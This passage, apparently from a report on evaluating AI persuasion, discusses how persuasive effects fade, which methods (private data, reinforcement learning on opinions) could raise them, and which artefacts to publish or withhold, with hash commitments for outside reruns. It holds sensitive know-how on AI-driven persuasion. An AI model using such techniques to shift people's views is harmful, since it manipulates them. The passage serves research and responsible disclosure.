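With E = 10 pp and r = 0.4 (close to the one-month result), monthly conversations would keep the effect between 6.7 pp just before each conversation and 16.7 pp just after.

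The assumption that every conversation is equally persuasive is doubtful. Later conversations could have less effect because people reach the end of the rating scale, hear the same arguments again and may get annoyed. They could also have more effect if the model learned what a person cares about or gained their trust. Many people took part in the 2026 experiments several times, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. The researchers leave the question of repeated conversations to future work.

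The experiments also left out some methods a well-equipped actor would use, such as using private data about each person and reinforcement learning on real people's opinions. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate how persuasive a determined actor could be, even if they overestimate the effect of an ordinary campaign.

Experiments have shown that persuasive effects fade, while the gains from repetition and richer methods are only possibilities. This justifies doubting claims that AI could permanently change a country's opinions. It is a weaker reason for a developer to relax its safeguards, because many of the harms they are meant to prevent don't require a lasting change of mind.

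### What to publish and what to withhold

A complete report would also help someone who wants to manipulate people. Researchers can decide what to leave out by weighing how hard it would be for that person to recreate each item against what other readers would lose without it.

| Item | Cost of recreating it | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| The general strategy, such as giving many facts | Almost nothing | Any idea of what produced the effect |
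| The effect of each method | Thousands of conversations | The evidence for the maximum |
| The exact prompt | Little for a good one, more for the best of many | The chance to rerun the same condition |
| Transcripts marked with changes of opinion | £84,000 to £170,000 in pay for a set as large as the one in the *Science* study | The chance to check attempts, claims and accuracy |
| The trained reward model | The cost of those transcripts plus training | The chance to repeat the selection of replies |

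Withholding the transcripts and the reward model slows an attacker the most, because they are expensive to recreate and ready to use. Hiding the general strategy would achieve little, since anyone can ask a model for facts. Whether to publish the effect of each method is harder to decide. Knowing that SFT added almost nothing and the reward model added 2.32 pp could save an attacker months of work, but without those results nobody could judge the maximum or plan a defense. The *Science* study has already made them public.

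Whether to publish the exact prompt is harder to decide. Hackenburg and colleagues published theirs, which was reasonable for ordinary instructions on political issues. An evaluator who had searched hundreds of prompts for the one that best persuades people to hand over money would have a better reason to keep it private.

Withholding transcripts still limits outside checking significantly. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues published data that reproduce all the reported results, including measures they had calculated from the transcripts, so other researchers can check the averages and confidence intervals. But with only 24 example conversations, other researchers can't recount the claims across the whole dataset or test whether another feature of the conversations explains the results better. This matters because the number of claims is central to the team's explanation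 of why AI outperformed humans.

Sharing a secret prompt with trusted outsiders could restore some of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents. Under the EU Code, developers can show that a result is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office their data, code and elicitation techniques. The Code also requires them to involve independent evaluators in most cases. An outside team could test the secret prompt on new participants and publish only the measured effect. This rerun would also protect against the winner's curse.

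For this to work, readers must be able to trust that the outside team tested the same prompt. When the search ends, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the prompt but changes if anyone edits a single character. The outside team would then check that the prompt it received produces the same hash. Commercial models are harder to hold fixed because developers can change or withdraw them at any time, so the outside team should rerun the test while the original release is still available.
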